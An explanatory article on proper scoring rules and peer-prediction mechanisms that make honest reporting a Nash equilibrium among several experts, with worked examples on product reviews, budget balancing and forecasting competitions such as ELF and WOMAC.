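# Scoring rules for several experts in which honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium

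## What is a scoring rule, and what changes when there are several experts?

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's payment based on the probabilities the forecaster reported and the event that then happened. Meteorologists were the first to use such rules, to grade weather forecasts, and economists and psychologists later used them to elicit honest opinions. The principal is the party who asks for the forecast and pays for it. An expert is anyone who holds private information and is paid for a report.

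With several experts, the principal can also make one expert's payment depend on what the others report. Honest reporting may then be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no expert gains by lying if the others are honest. This guarantee is weaker than the one available for a single forecaster of tomorrow's weather. Whether the principal has to settle for it depends on what she can observe and how she uses the reports.

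### Proper scoring rules

The most obvious way to pay an expert for a weather forecast is to pay the probability they gave to the weather that occurred, but this encourages them to exaggerate. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of an expert who believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. An honest report earns this expert 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54 on average, while a report of 100% sunny earns 0.7.

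A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting one's true belief maximises expected payment, and *strictly proper* if every other report earns less. Write $S(x,j)$ for the payment when the expert reports the distribution $x$ and outcome $j$ occurs. The rule is proper if, for every belief $p$ and every report $x$,

$$\sum_j p_j\,S(p,j)\;\ge\;\sum_j p_j\,S(x,j),$$

and strictly proper if equality holds only when $x=p$. A flat fee is proper in this sense, since a lie gains nothing, but honesty gains nothing either. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a less trivial case: a rule that pays 1 if the outcome the expert ranked as most likely occurs. An expert who believes in rain with probability 0.7 earns 0.7 on average from any report above one half, so the principal learns which side of one half the belief is on and nothing more.

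The best-known strictly proper rule is the quadratic rule, or Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier, in 1950, with first looking for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. For a yes/no event and a reported probability $x$, one version pays $1-(1-x)^2$ if the event happens and $1-x^2$ if it does not. An expert who believes the probability is $p$ therefore expects

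$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2]+(1-p)\,[1-x^2]\;=\;1-p(1-p)-(x-p)^2 .$$

The report $x$ appears only in the last term, which is zero when $x=p$ and negative otherwise. That proves strict properness.

An expert who believes the event has probability 0.7 and reports honestly is paid 0.91 if it happens and 0.51 if it does not, for an expected payment of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. A report of 0.9 pays 0.99 or 0.19, for an expected payment of 0.75. The exaggeration costs the expert 0.04 on average, the square of the distance between 0.7 and 0.9. Small lies cost very little; a report of 0.72 loses only 0.0004. The rule stays proper if the principal multiplies all payments by a positive constant or adds a constant to them, so she can strengthen the incentive by scaling up the payments if she is willing to spend more.

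The logarithmic rule, which goes back to I. J. Good in 1952, gives a score of $\ln x_j$, the logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to the outcome that occurred. The expected loss from reporting $x$ instead of $p$ is $\sum_j p_j \ln(p_j/x_j)$, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. With belief 0.7, a report of 0.9 lowers the expected score by about 0.15. The two rules differ most for extreme reports. If an event happens after an expert gave it probability zero, the loss is bounded under the quadratic rule and infinite under the logarithmic rule. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the quadratic rule (as the Brier score) and Metaculus, another such site, uses the logarithmic rule. Many papers write these scores as penalties, which only reverses the signs, so lower numbers are better.

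### One curve behind every proper rule

Every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function: a curve that never bends downwards, so that any straight line touching it lies on or below it everywhere. To build a rule for a yes/no event, draw such a curve $G$ over the probabilities from 0 to 1. When the expert reports $x$, draw the tangent to the curve at $x$. The height of the tangent at 1 is the payment if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the payment if it does not:

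$$S(x,1)=G(x)+(1-x)\,G'(x),\qquad S(x,0)=G(x)-x\,G'(x).$$

The quadratic rule above comes from $G(x)=1-x+x^2$. At a report of 0.9, $G$ has value 0.91 and slope 0.8, so the tangent line there equals 0.99 at $x=1$ and 0.19 at $x=0$. These are the two payments already computed.

The picture also shows why an honest report maximizes the expert's expected payment. His expected payment is the average of the tangent's two end heights, weighted by his belief, which equals the tangent's height at his belief. If he reports honestly, the tangent touches the curve there, and if he reports anything else, it lies below the curve. With a belief of 0.7, for example, he expects 0.79 from reporting 0.7 and 0.75 from reporting 0.9.

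Conversely, every proper rule gives a convex curve when the expected payment from honest reporting is plotted against the expert's belief. Under any rule, the expected payment from a fixed report is a straight line in the expert's belief. If the rule is proper, honest reporting earns the highest of these expected payments at every belief, so its curve is the upper edge of the lines, which is convex. John McCarthy found this characterisation in 1956 and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous and more general version, in which strictly proper rules correspond to strictly convex functions, those without straight stretches. The rule that pays 1 for ranking the right outcome first has a V-shaped curve. All reports on one arm of the V share a tangent, so the expert is indifferent among them.

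This assumes that the expert cares about average payment and has no other stake in the event. An expert who dislikes risk will move the report away from their belief. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) covers experts who value a payment $s$ at $-e^{-\theta s}$, where a larger $\theta$ means a stronger dislike of risk. A rule is proper for such an expert exactly when the values $-e^{-\theta s}$ form a proper rule in the ordinary sense. The quadratic rule does not meet this condition. With $\theta=1$ and belief 0.7, the best report under the version above is about 0.64, because a report nearer one half narrows the gap between the two possible payments. A principal who knows $\theta$ can choose payments that make honest reporting best again.

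### Signals, priors and equilibrium

Several experts usually know different things. A *signal* is the private information an expert observes. The *common prior* is the probability distribution over signals and outcomes that all experts share before they observe anything. The *information structure* is the full description of who can observe what, and with what probabilities.

In an example from Neyman, a coin lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, and the two cases are equally likely. Two experts each watch one flip in private. Suppose the principal wants the probability that a later flip will land heads. Before watching, both experts would answer 1/2. An expert who sees heads updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis and rescaling so that the results add up to one. Heads is twice as likely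 from the 2/3 coin, so the probability of that coin rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The forecast for the later flip becomes 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. After tails it would be 4/9.

Suppose both experts see heads. The right forecast is 3/5 if they watched different flips, because the evidence accumulates, but it stays at 5/9 if they watched the same flip, because there is only one piece of evidence. Each expert alone believes 5/9 in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the principal needs the information structure, which specifies how the signals are related.

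This theory relies heavily on the common prior. *Bayesian Games* (2025), a set of lecture notes from Brown University, calls it a strong assumption because it implies that experts' beliefs differ only when their information differs, so experts who saw the same evidence cannot disagree.

With private signals, a strategy is a plan that names a report for every signal the expert might receive. A Nash equilibrium in such a game, often called a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies from which no expert can profitably depart alone. If $\sigma_i$ is expert $i$'s strategy, $s_i$ the signal and $u_i$ the payment, then for every signal and every alternative report $r$,

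$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(\sigma_i(s_i),\sigma_{-i}(s_{-i}))\mid s_i\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(r,\sigma_{-i}(s_{-i}))\mid s_i\big].$$

The subscript $-i$ refers to every expert except $i$, and the expectation is also over any outcome that affects the payment. An equilibrium is *honest* if every expert's strategy is to report truthfully. A *dominant strategy* satisfies the same inequality whatever strategies the others use, so an expert who has one doesn't need to predict what the others will do.

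Shared goals alone do not make honesty an equilibrium. Magazinnik, in *Static Games of Incomplete Information*, analyses three jurors who decide by majority and all want the right verdict. They start from a probability $\pi$ above one half that the defendant is guilty, and each receives an independent signal that is correct with probability $p$. A juror's vote matters only when the other two split. If those two vote according to their signals, a split means that their signals cancel, so the juror has only the prior and her own signal to go on. With $\pi=0.8$ and $p=0.7$, a juror whose signal points to innocence still believes the defendant is guilty with probability of about 63%, so she does better to vote to convict. Voting according to one's signal is an equilibrium only if the signal is at least as strong as the prior, $p\ge\pi$.

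Even then, honest voting is not dominant, because it may stop being a juror's best choice when the others are not honest. Let $\pi=0.6$ and $p=0.7$, and suppose one colleague always votes to convict and another votes against her own signal. The remaining juror's vote matters only when the contrarian votes to acquit, which means the contrarian's signal pointed to guilt. If the remaining juror's own signal points to innocence, the two signals cancel and the probability of guilt is again 0.6, so she should vote to convict, against her own signal.

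### Three situations

Whether the principal can simply hand each expert a separate proper scoring rule depends on which of three situations she is in.

**The outcome is observable and the reports do not affect it.** Weather forecasting is the standard example. A separate proper scoring rule for each expert is enough to make honesty a dominant strategy, because each expert's payment depends only on his own report and the weather. The experts need not share a common prior, and the principal can set the payments without knowing the information structure.

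Waggoner (2017) points out in *Proper Scoring Rules and Prediction Markets* that they leave two practical problems. The principal pays repeatedly for the same information when the experts agree, and she may not know how to combine their forecasts when they differ. The coin example shows that agreement can be just as hard to interpret, because two reports of 5/9 may call for a forecast of 5/9 or of 3/5, so honest probabilities don't always give the principal all the information she needs.

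**The outcome is observable, but the reports decide the action.** A principal wants to fund whichever of two projects is more likely to succeed. Project A succeeds with probability 0.5 and project B with probability 0.1. She asks an expert for both probabilities, funds the project with the higher one, and applies the quadratic rule to the forecast for that project. Honest reports lead her to fund A and earn the expert 0.75 on average. If he reports 0.05 for A and a truthful 0.1 for B, she funds B and he earns 0.91 on average, because B's outcome is easier to predict than A's. She cannot check his report on A because she never funds it. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, give a more extreme example, in which the best action leads to any of $m$ outcomes with equal probability and a bad action always leads to the same outcome. Under their form of the quadratic rule, an honest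 forecast earns $1/m$ for the good action and 1 for the bad one.

Adding a second expert does not solve this problem. Suppose two experts both know the true probabilities, and the principal averages their reports before she chooses. If one is honest, the other can report 0 for A and 0.41 for B. The averages are then 0.25 and 0.255, so she funds B. The dishonest expert's forecast for B is inaccurate, but it still earns about 0.81 on average, more than the 0.75 from honesty. So honest reporting is not an equilibrium when each expert is paid by a separate proper rule. The principal needs a decision scoring rule, which is a payment formula for an expert whose recommendation she follows, and with several experts the payments have to be designed jointly. Oesterheld and Conitzer require a Nash equilibrium in which the principal takes an optimal action whatever signals the experts receive.

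**Sometimes no one observes the outcome.** *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) mentions questions such as whether someone is happy or how long their commute takes. Neyman adds the rise in the Earth's temperature over the 21st century, which will be known too late, and homework that students grade for one another because the instructor has no time to do it. An ordinary scoring rule needs both a report and an outcome, so it cannot produce a score in these cases.

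The principal still has the other experts' reports. In the coin example with separate flips, an expert who saw heads believes the other saw heads with probability 5/9, and an expert who saw tails believes so with probability 4/9. Peer prediction therefore uses the other expert's report in place of the missing outcome and pays an expert by how well his own report predicts it. This depends on the other expert being honest. If the other says "heads" whatever the flip showed, an expert's own flip carries no information about that report, and he has no reason to base his own report on what he saw.

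## Why does honesty become an equilibrium when each payment assumes that the others are honest?

In the coin example, one expert's honest report gives the principal something to score the other expert against. The same reasoning covers any number of experts and any kind of signal:

1. Pick one expert and suppose that all the others report honestly.
2. Their reports then equal their signals, which nobody chose. To the expert in question the reports are a random variable, like tomorrow's weather: he does not know its value and cannot influence it.
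3. His own signal tells him something about that variable, so he has a belief about it.
4. Pay him by a strictly proper scoring rule for a forecast of that variable. He then earns the most on average if the forecast matches his true belief, so honesty is his best reply.
5. Do the same for every other expert.

After the last step, no expert can gain by lying if the others are honest, which is the definition of an honest equilibrium.

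Step 1 holds the other experts' strategies fixed at honest reporting, as the test for any Nash equilibrium does. It therefore shows only that no expert can gain by reporting dishonestly if the others are honest. The argument would be circular if it used that assumption to conclude that the experts will in fact be honest, which is what the principal wants. Driving on the right passes the same test, because each driver is safest on the right if everyone else drives there. Driving on the left also passes, so the test doesn't determine which side a country will adopt.

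The assumption in step 1 that the other experts are honest is also why honesty is not a dominant strategy here, although it is one for weather forecasters. If a colleague guesses or lies, an expert whose payment depends on that colleague's report faces a different random variable, and his best report may change.

Step 2 requires the reports to be simultaneous, or at least secret until everyone involved has reported. If colleagues can read an expert's report before they write theirs, he may be able to influence what they write. If he can read theirs first, he has nothing left to predict.

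Oesterheld and Conitzer apply this general argument to experts who advise on a decision. Their payments take the other experts' evidence as given, so honest reporting is an equilibrium for every information structure.

### The peer-prediction method

The best-known application is the peer-prediction method for product reviews, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004). They trace the idea to work in the late 1970s and 1980s by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet and by Crémer and McLean, who showed that a principal can generally use payments to extract private information when it is correlated across people. In 1990 Johnson, Pratt and Zeckhauser built such payments from proper scoring rules.

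In the model, a product has a type $t$, its quality, which nobody observes directly. The experts and the principal share a prior $p(t)$ over the types. Each expert tries the product and receives a signal $s$ with probability $f(s\mid t)$. The experts' signals are independent given the type, but because the type is unknown, one expert's signal is evidence about another's. For example, if my new camera takes poor pictures, yours of the same model is more likely to as well.

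Each expert reports a signal and nothing else. For each expert the principal chooses a *reference expert*, the one whose report she will use to score him. She then uses Bayes' rule to work out what someone with the reported signal would believe about the reference expert's signal:

$$g(s'\mid s)=\sum_t f(s'\mid t)\,\frac{f(s\mid t)\,p(t)}{\Pr(s)}.$$

Finally, the principal scores this forecast against the reference expert's report, using a strictly proper rule. The expert does not have to state a probability or do any updating himself, provided he trusts the principal to update correctly. The principal uses his one report to derive his own forecast, and can also use it as the outcome against which she scores another expert's forecast.

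The proof needs one condition, which is that an expert's signal is *stochastically relevant* for the reference expert's signal. This means that different signals always lead the expert to different beliefs about the reference expert's signal. In symbols, for any two signals $s\neq\hat s$ there is some $s'$ for which $g(s'\mid s)\neq g(s'\mid \hat s)$.

Now suppose the reference expert is honest. An expert who observed $s$ and reports $a$ expects

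$$\sum_{s'} g(s'\mid s)\;S\big(g(\cdot\mid a),\,s'\big),$$

where $S$ is the scoring rule. This is the expected score of the forecast $g(\cdot\mid a)$ for someone whose belief is $g(\cdot\mid s)$. Because $S$ is strictly proper, the sum is largest only when the two distributions are the same, and by stochastic relevance they are the same only when $a=s$. Honesty is therefore the unique best reply after every signal. The same holds for each expert, so honest reporting is a *strict* Nash equilibrium, one in which a lone liar actually loses.

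How demanding is stochastic relevance? Miller and colleagues prove that it fails only by coincidence, for a set of priors and signal probabilities of measure zero. With two types, H and L, and two signals, h and l, the reason is easy to see, because

$$g(h\mid s)=f(h\mid L)+\big[f(h\mid H)-f(h\mid L)\big]\Pr(H\mid s).$$

The two beliefs are the same only if both types produce h equally often, in which case the signals carry no information about the product. With more signals, two beliefs can naturally be the same. For example, if the difference between four stars and five depends only on a reviewer's mood, both signals lead to the same belief about the next reviewer, and no score for predicting that reviewer can distinguish the two signals.

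*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for research in economic theory, discusses the extreme case, in which the quantity used to score an expert is independent of the expert's own signal. Its example is a scheme for eliciting honest grades that an internal reviewer had rejected. In this case, the scheme elicits only the prior average, and an expert who always gives the same report does at least as well as an honest one.

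### A worked example

Miller and colleagues illustrate the method with a product that is equally likely to be type H or type L. The signal h has probability 0.85 under H and 0.45 under L, so its overall probability is 0.65.

An expert who observes h raises the probability of type H from 0.5 to about 0.65 and believes with probability 0.71 that the reference expert also saw h. (The 2004 manuscript has 0.51 here, but its later calculation uses 0.71.) An expert who observes l lowers the probability of type H to about 0.21, but still believes with probability 0.54 that the reference expert saw h.

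Under the logarithmic rule the principal pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the reference expert's report:

| | Reference expert reports h | Reference expert reports l |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reports h | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Expert reports l | −0.62 | −0.77 |

Before rounding, an expert who saw l expects −0.69 if he reports l and −0.76 if he reports h. An expert who saw h expects −0.60 if he reports h and −0.67 if he reports l. In both cases, honest reporting raises his expected payment by about 0.07.

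All four payments are negative, but the principal can add 1.24 to each so that nobody owes her money. This leaves the comparison between honesty and lying unchanged. Witkowski and Parkes make the same kind of adjustment in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, in an example where the worst logarithmic score is −1.43.

In the bottom row of the table, an expert who reports l earns more when he and the reference expert disagree than when they agree. This happens because the principal is scoring a forecast, and even after a report of l, that forecast gives h a probability of more than one half.

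### Why paying for simple agreement fails

Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this example if the principal skips the Bayesian updating and pays 1 whenever two reports match. An expert who saw l expects an honest reference expert to report h with probability 0.54, so he earns 0.54 on average by falsely reporting h and 0.46 by reporting l. Experts who saw h also do best to report h. Everyone therefore reports h, and the principal learns nothing from the reports.

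The problem is worst when one answer is very common. Miller and colleagues mention a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller with an excellent record. The buyer still expects the next customer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreement would lead her to withhold her complaint, which is the kind of report a rating system most needs.

The two payment schemes differ in the belief at which an expert switches from one report to the other. If the principal pays for agreement, the expert should report h whenever he believes that the reference expert will report h with probability above one half. His two possible beliefs, 0.54 and 0.71, are both above one half, so he should report h in either case. Under the logarithmic payments in the table, the switch comes at about 0.63, so he should report h only when his belief is 0.71. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) prove in *Putting Peer Prediction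 Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that, with two positively correlated signals, every strictly proper rule puts the switch strictly between the two beliefs.

With two signals, peer prediction is a payment for agreement with unequal prizes. The principal can add any amount that depends only on the reference expert's report without changing the incentives of the expert being scored, who has no control over that report. Adding 0.62 to the first column of the table and 1.24 to the second gives 0.28 for agreement on h, 0.48 for agreement on l, and nothing for disagreement. Agreeing on the rarer answer earns the larger prize. An expert who saw l now expects about 0.22 from reporting l and 0.15 from falsely reporting h, the same gap of 0.07 as before.

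Equal prizes are sometimes good enough. In an example from Witkowski and Parkes, a camera is good with probability 0.7, and buyers have a good experience with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.1 if it is not. A satisfied buyer believes that another buyer is satisfied with probability 0.76, and a dissatisfied one believes so with probability 0.34. Because one half lies between these probabilities, each buyer expects to be in the majority, and rewarding agreement equally would work. But the principal has to know roughly where the beliefs lie to tell that equal prizes are enough.

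Kong and colleagues give another example, in which honesty earns more than lying. A restaurant satisfies each customer with some fixed probability, which is equally likely to be anything between 2/5 and 4/5. A satisfied customer puts the probability that another customer is satisfied at 0.62, and a dissatisfied customer puts it at 0.57. Under their version of the quadratic rule, a satisfied customer earns 0.530 by being honest and 0.524 by lying, and a dissatisfied customer earns 0.509 by being honest and 0.503 by lying.

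The gain from honesty is only 0.006 here, because a single meal is weak evidence of what the next customer will experience. Stochastic relevance almost always holds, and it guarantees an incentive for honesty, but that incentive can be tiny. The principal may have to scale up the payments a great deal before careful attention is worth anyone's effort.

### How honest do the others have to be?

An expert's best report depends on what he expects the others to report. In the worked example, he should report h exactly when he thinks the probability that the reference expert will report h is above the break-even point of 0.63.

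Honesty is an expert's best reply when the reference expert is honest, but it may not be otherwise. If the reference expert always says h, the probability of an h report is 1, and the other expert should say h whatever he saw. It is therefore also an equilibrium for both experts to always say h, although their reports are then uninformative. This equilibrium pays each of them −0.34, more than the average of −0.63 from honesty. If the reference expert instead swaps the two signals, reporting l for h and h for l, the probability of an h report is 0.46 for an expert who saw l and 0.29 for one who saw h. Both probabilities are below 0.63, the level above which h is the better report, so the expert's best reply is to say l every time.

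Because the equilibrium is strict, an expert does not have to be certain that the reference expert is honest. Suppose he thinks the reference expert is usually honest but occasionally reports h without looking at the product. Honesty remains his best reply as long as he thinks the chance of this is below about 20%. If the careless report is l instead, the limit is about 12%.

### Balancing the budget

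If scores are paid in money, the principal may not want to fund them herself. Even if they are only points, steady inflation would make the totals hard to interpret. With at least three experts, she can make the transfers sum to zero. Each expert receives his own score and also covers the score of one other expert, paying it if it is positive and collecting the penalty if it is negative. The only restriction is that nobody may cover a score that his own report helps to determine. In the first version of their paper, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) already charged each payment to someone other than the person whose report was being predicted.

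Suppose there are three experts, and the principal scores expert 1 against expert 2, expert 2 against expert 3, and expert 3 against expert 1. Expert 1 can then pay expert 2's score, which depends only on the reports of experts 2 and 3. Similarly, expert 2 can pay expert 3's score, and expert 3 can pay expert 1's.

If the reports in the worked example are h, l and h, the scores are −1.24, −0.62 and −0.34. Expert 1 pays his own penalty of 1.24 and receives expert 2's penalty of 0.62, which leaves him with −0.62. Expert 2 ends up with −0.28 and expert 3 with +0.90, so the three amounts add up to zero. Expert 1's report cannot affect the 0.62 he receives, so receiving it doesn't change his incentive to be honest.

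Paying one expert's penalties to the other does not work when there are only two experts. Each expert's score depends on both reports, so an expert who collected the other's penalties would have a reason to misreport in order to lower the other's score.

Balance creates a problem with participation. If all the experts are equally well informed, each expects a net payment of zero. An expert who knows that his signals are less precise than the others' expects to lose, and would rather stay away. Even a well-informed expert will sometimes lose a round, so Miller and colleagues suggest collecting a bond from everyone beforehand, equal to the largest possible penalty, and returning it adjusted for the net payment. The bond stops experts from quitting once they learn that they have lost, but those who expect to lose on average would still rather stay away.

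### Reports that arrive one after another

Reviews usually appear one at a time, and later buyers benefit from seeing the earlier ones. To adapt the method to this, the principal publishes each report as it comes in, uses it to update the prior for everyone who follows, and scores each expert's report against the next expert's.

Suppose the first expert in the worked example reports h. The probability of type H rises to 0.65, which the second expert uses as his prior. If he also sees h, he believes that the third expert will see h with probability 0.76, and if he sees l, with probability 0.59. The principal recomputes the payments using these numbers instead of 0.71 and 0.54, and the same proof applies. She can nearly balance the budget by charging each expert's score to the expert two places later, so only the first two experts have no one else's score to pay.

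The last expert has no successor, so the principal has nothing to score him against. He has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, and if reporting takes any effort he may not bother. If his report is unreliable, the expert before him is predicting noise and loses his own reason to be honest, and the same can then happen to each earlier expert in turn. If reporting takes no effort, honesty is still an equilibrium, because the last expert loses nothing by telling the truth. But the other experts' incentives then depend on him telling the truth without any incentive to do so.

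Miller and colleagues solve this by closing the end of the chain into a ring. With ten experts, the principal can score expert 8 against expert 9, expert 9 against expert 10, and expert 10 against expert 8. She has to keep these three reports secret until all three are in. If expert 10 could read expert 8's report first, he would pick whichever report pays him more when scored against it. She could also divide all ten experts into rings, such as 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10, and publish each ring's reports before the next ring starts. This division balances the budget exactly and still lets later experts learn from most of the earlier ones. Alternatively, she could hold back an early report until the end and score the last experts against it.

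### What the principal has to know

Like ordinary scoring rules, the method assumes that experts care only about their average payment. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) notes that existing peer-prediction methods generally make this assumption by treating an expert's utility as a linear function of the score.

A principal who knows how strongly an expert dislikes risk can adjust the payments for it. If she does not know, Miller and colleagues suggest that she pay in lottery tickets, so that the score sets the probability of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who maximises expected utility wants that probability to be as high as possible, however much he dislikes risk. She can also score each expert against many reference experts and pay the average. This removes the risk of being matched with an unusual reference expert, but not the uncertainty about the product's type.

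Experts may also care about privacy. In *Buying Private Data without Verification*, Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2014) consider surveys on sensitive matters such as a person's HIV status. A payment that depends directly on two respondents' answers can reveal those answers. They instead score each respondent against a total for the whole group, with random noise added. Honest reporting can still be an equilibrium if the incentives remain strong enough despite the noise.

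A harder problem arises when an expert has other information that helps her predict the reference expert's report. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a review panel who also has some idea of how the panel's computer scientists will see a proposal. The principal asks only for her opinion of the proposal's quality and uses it to forecast the reference expert's report. If the economist can tell that this forecast is wrong, she may shade her report to move the forecast closer to what she expects. In the worst case she becomes a yes-man and reports what she thinks the boss will say. Asking her for a separate rating from each discipline's point of view helps, because she can then report the extra information.

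The main drawback of the method is that the principal must know the prior, including how often each type of product produces each signal. She cannot compute $g(s'\mid s)$ without it, and the experts must hold the same prior, though some error is tolerable. In the worked example, if the principal sets the payments believing that type H has probability 0.5, experts who share a different prior still report honestly as long as their probability for H is between about 0.29 and 0.74. If their probability is 0.9, an expert who saw l believes that the reference expert saw h with probability 0.73. That is above the break-even point of 0.63, so he reports h, and so does everyone else.

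Miller and colleagues propose to estimate the prior from past ratings. In their illustration there are nine types of product, which satisfy 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of customers, and the principal counts how many earlier products were of each type. Witkowski and Parkes object that if people rated those earlier products honestly without being paid for it, the principal did not need the method, and if the ratings were not honest, she cannot learn the correct prior from them.

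The objection is strong for a site that can rely only on its own users. It is weaker if the principal can pay a few testers she trusts to rate a sample of products, since the prior only has to be roughly right. But the testers' ratings cannot make the experts share her estimate of how the products perform, and Witkowski and Parkes think it unreasonable to expect every user to have the same prior. Their own methods ask each expert for a belief before he tries the product and a report afterwards, so the principal no longer has to know the prior.

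## How can forecasters be scored against one another?

If experts forecast an event that they cannot influence and the principal will observe, she can make honest reporting a dominant strategy by paying each expert under a separate proper scoring rule, without knowing the prior. But Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that most real forecasting takes place in contests where only the top scorers win anything. One large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is easier to pay out. It also makes each forecaster's success depend on what the others report, so honest reporting is no longer the best strategy.

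### A prize for the best score

Suppose two forecasters predict the same event, and the one with the higher quadratic score wins. One of them believes the probability is 0.7 and expects his rival to report 0.8. If he reports 0.7, he wins only if the event does not happen, which he thinks has probability 0.3. If he reports 0.81, he wins whenever the event happens, so his chance of winning rises to 0.7. A forecaster who cares only about winning will therefore prefer to report 0.81, even though it lowers his expected score by 0.0121.

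The rival can reason in the same way, which pushes the reports towards 0 and 1. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) works out the equilibrium when one forecaster knows the true probability and the other has only a prior of one half. The informed forecaster reports 0 or 1, whichever is nearer the truth, and the other picks 0 or 1 at random. If the true probability is 0.3, the informed forecaster wins 60% of the time, and the principal learns from him only that the probability is below one half.

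Real contestants do this too. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on college basketball results on the data-science site Kaggle. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest can always make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative. Suppose there is one event and the rivals' reports are fixed. A forecaster's report then wins whether or not the event happens, only if it happens, only if it doesn't, or never. Since there are infinitely many possible reports and only these four results, many different reports must do equally well.

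### Choosing the winner by lottery

Their remedy is to let the scores set each forecaster's chance of winning. In the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

$$f_i=\frac1n+\frac1n\Big(S(x_i,j)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}S(x_k,j)\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of forecasters and $S$ is a strictly proper rule with scores between 0 and 1. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which goes up or down according to how his score compares with the average of the others. The chances are never negative and always add up to one.

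A forecaster cannot affect the part of the formula that contains his rivals' scores, so he maximises his chance of winning by maximising his own expected score. In the example above, an honest report of 0.7 wins with probability 0.475 if the event happens and 0.575 if it does not, or 0.505 on average. Reporting 0.81 lowers the average to 0.499. Honest reporting is therefore a dominant strategy, even for a forecaster who thinks his rivals know more than he does. His attitude to risk does not matter, as with payment in lottery tickets.

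The drawback is that the winner depends heavily on luck. With $n$ forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, so the best of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. The best forecaster is still more likely to win than anyone else. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no other contest that encourages honest reporting can give the better forecaster a higher chance of winning.

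With many events, the principal can run a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 1 as the number of independent events grows. Honest reporting remains strictly best if news about one event would not change forecasters' beliefs about another.

However, the number of events needed may be impractical. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Frongillo and colleagues that this number grows like $n\log n$, whereas an ordinary contest among honest forecasters needs only about $\log n$. Frongillo's group proposed a different randomised contest that also needs only about $\log n$ events, but forecasters in it are only approximately honest. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no important competition that has used either method, and they suspect that organisers dislike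 leaving the result to chance.

### Does the ordinary contest become honest with many events?

Monroe and colleagues show that when a contest rewards the highest total and one forecaster is far ahead of the rest, having many events does not remove the incentive to exaggerate, although organisers often assume it does.

In one example, each event has a probability of either $p$ or $1-p$. One forecaster knows which, and the others know nothing and report 0.5. Suppose there are 32 events and $p$ is 0.9. If the informed forecaster reports 0.9 for the likelier outcome of each event, he beats the others when at least 23 of those outcomes occur. If he reports 0.7, halfway between his belief and theirs, he needs only 20. Reporting 0.7 therefore gives him a better chance of winning, although it lowers his expected score.

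In this example, the forecaster distorts his report a lot for little gain. Hedging raises his chance of winning from about 99.9% to almost 100%, so even a slight preference for honesty could be enough to make him report truthfully. The result still rules out a general theorem that everyone reports honestly when there are many events, because the best reply stays well away from the truth however many events there are.

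Monroe and colleagues also prove that, under a proper scoring rule, two closely matched forecasters who are unsure how the other will score do best to report almost honestly. Each forecaster's chance of winning then rises almost in a straight line with his score, so he gains most by maximising his expected score. More events help only while the two remain closely matched, because a long enough contest will separate them if one is slightly better. Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to return with more than two good forecasters, since each then has to beat the best of the others. They suggest that organisers reveal less on public leaderboards, so that fewer contestants know they are far ahead or far behind.

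### Scoring against the best of the crowd

Luck matters so much in these contests partly because a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. If an event with probability 0.05 happens, a forecaster who said 0.06 scores worse than one who carelessly said 0.3.

WOMAC (Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd) scores each forecast against an estimate of the probability instead of the outcome. To score one forecaster on one question, the principal sets aside his forecasts and that question's outcome. She uses the remaining questions to identify the most accurate of the other forecasters, then averages their forecasts on that question. The forecaster's penalty is his squared distance from this average, and the forecaster with the lowest total penalty wins.

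Srinivasan and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first concerns an ideal contest in which the principal knows the true probabilities and scores forecasts against them. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium in this contest if forecasters' errors are symmetric around the truth and each forecaster considers the truth less likely the further it lies from his own estimate. A forecaster who moves his report away from his estimate wins some cases in which the truth lies in the direction he moved, but he loses the mirror-image cases on the other side, which are more likely. The theorem is compatible with the impossibility result of Witkowski and colleagues because they require honesty to be best whatever the others do.

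The theorem does not cover WOMAC itself, in which the principal scores forecasts against other forecasts. A contestant might therefore try to guess his peers' forecasts. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that the principal picks those peers by their accuracy on real outcomes, so the contestant should expect their forecasts to be close to the truth. This is plausible, but they have not proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium.

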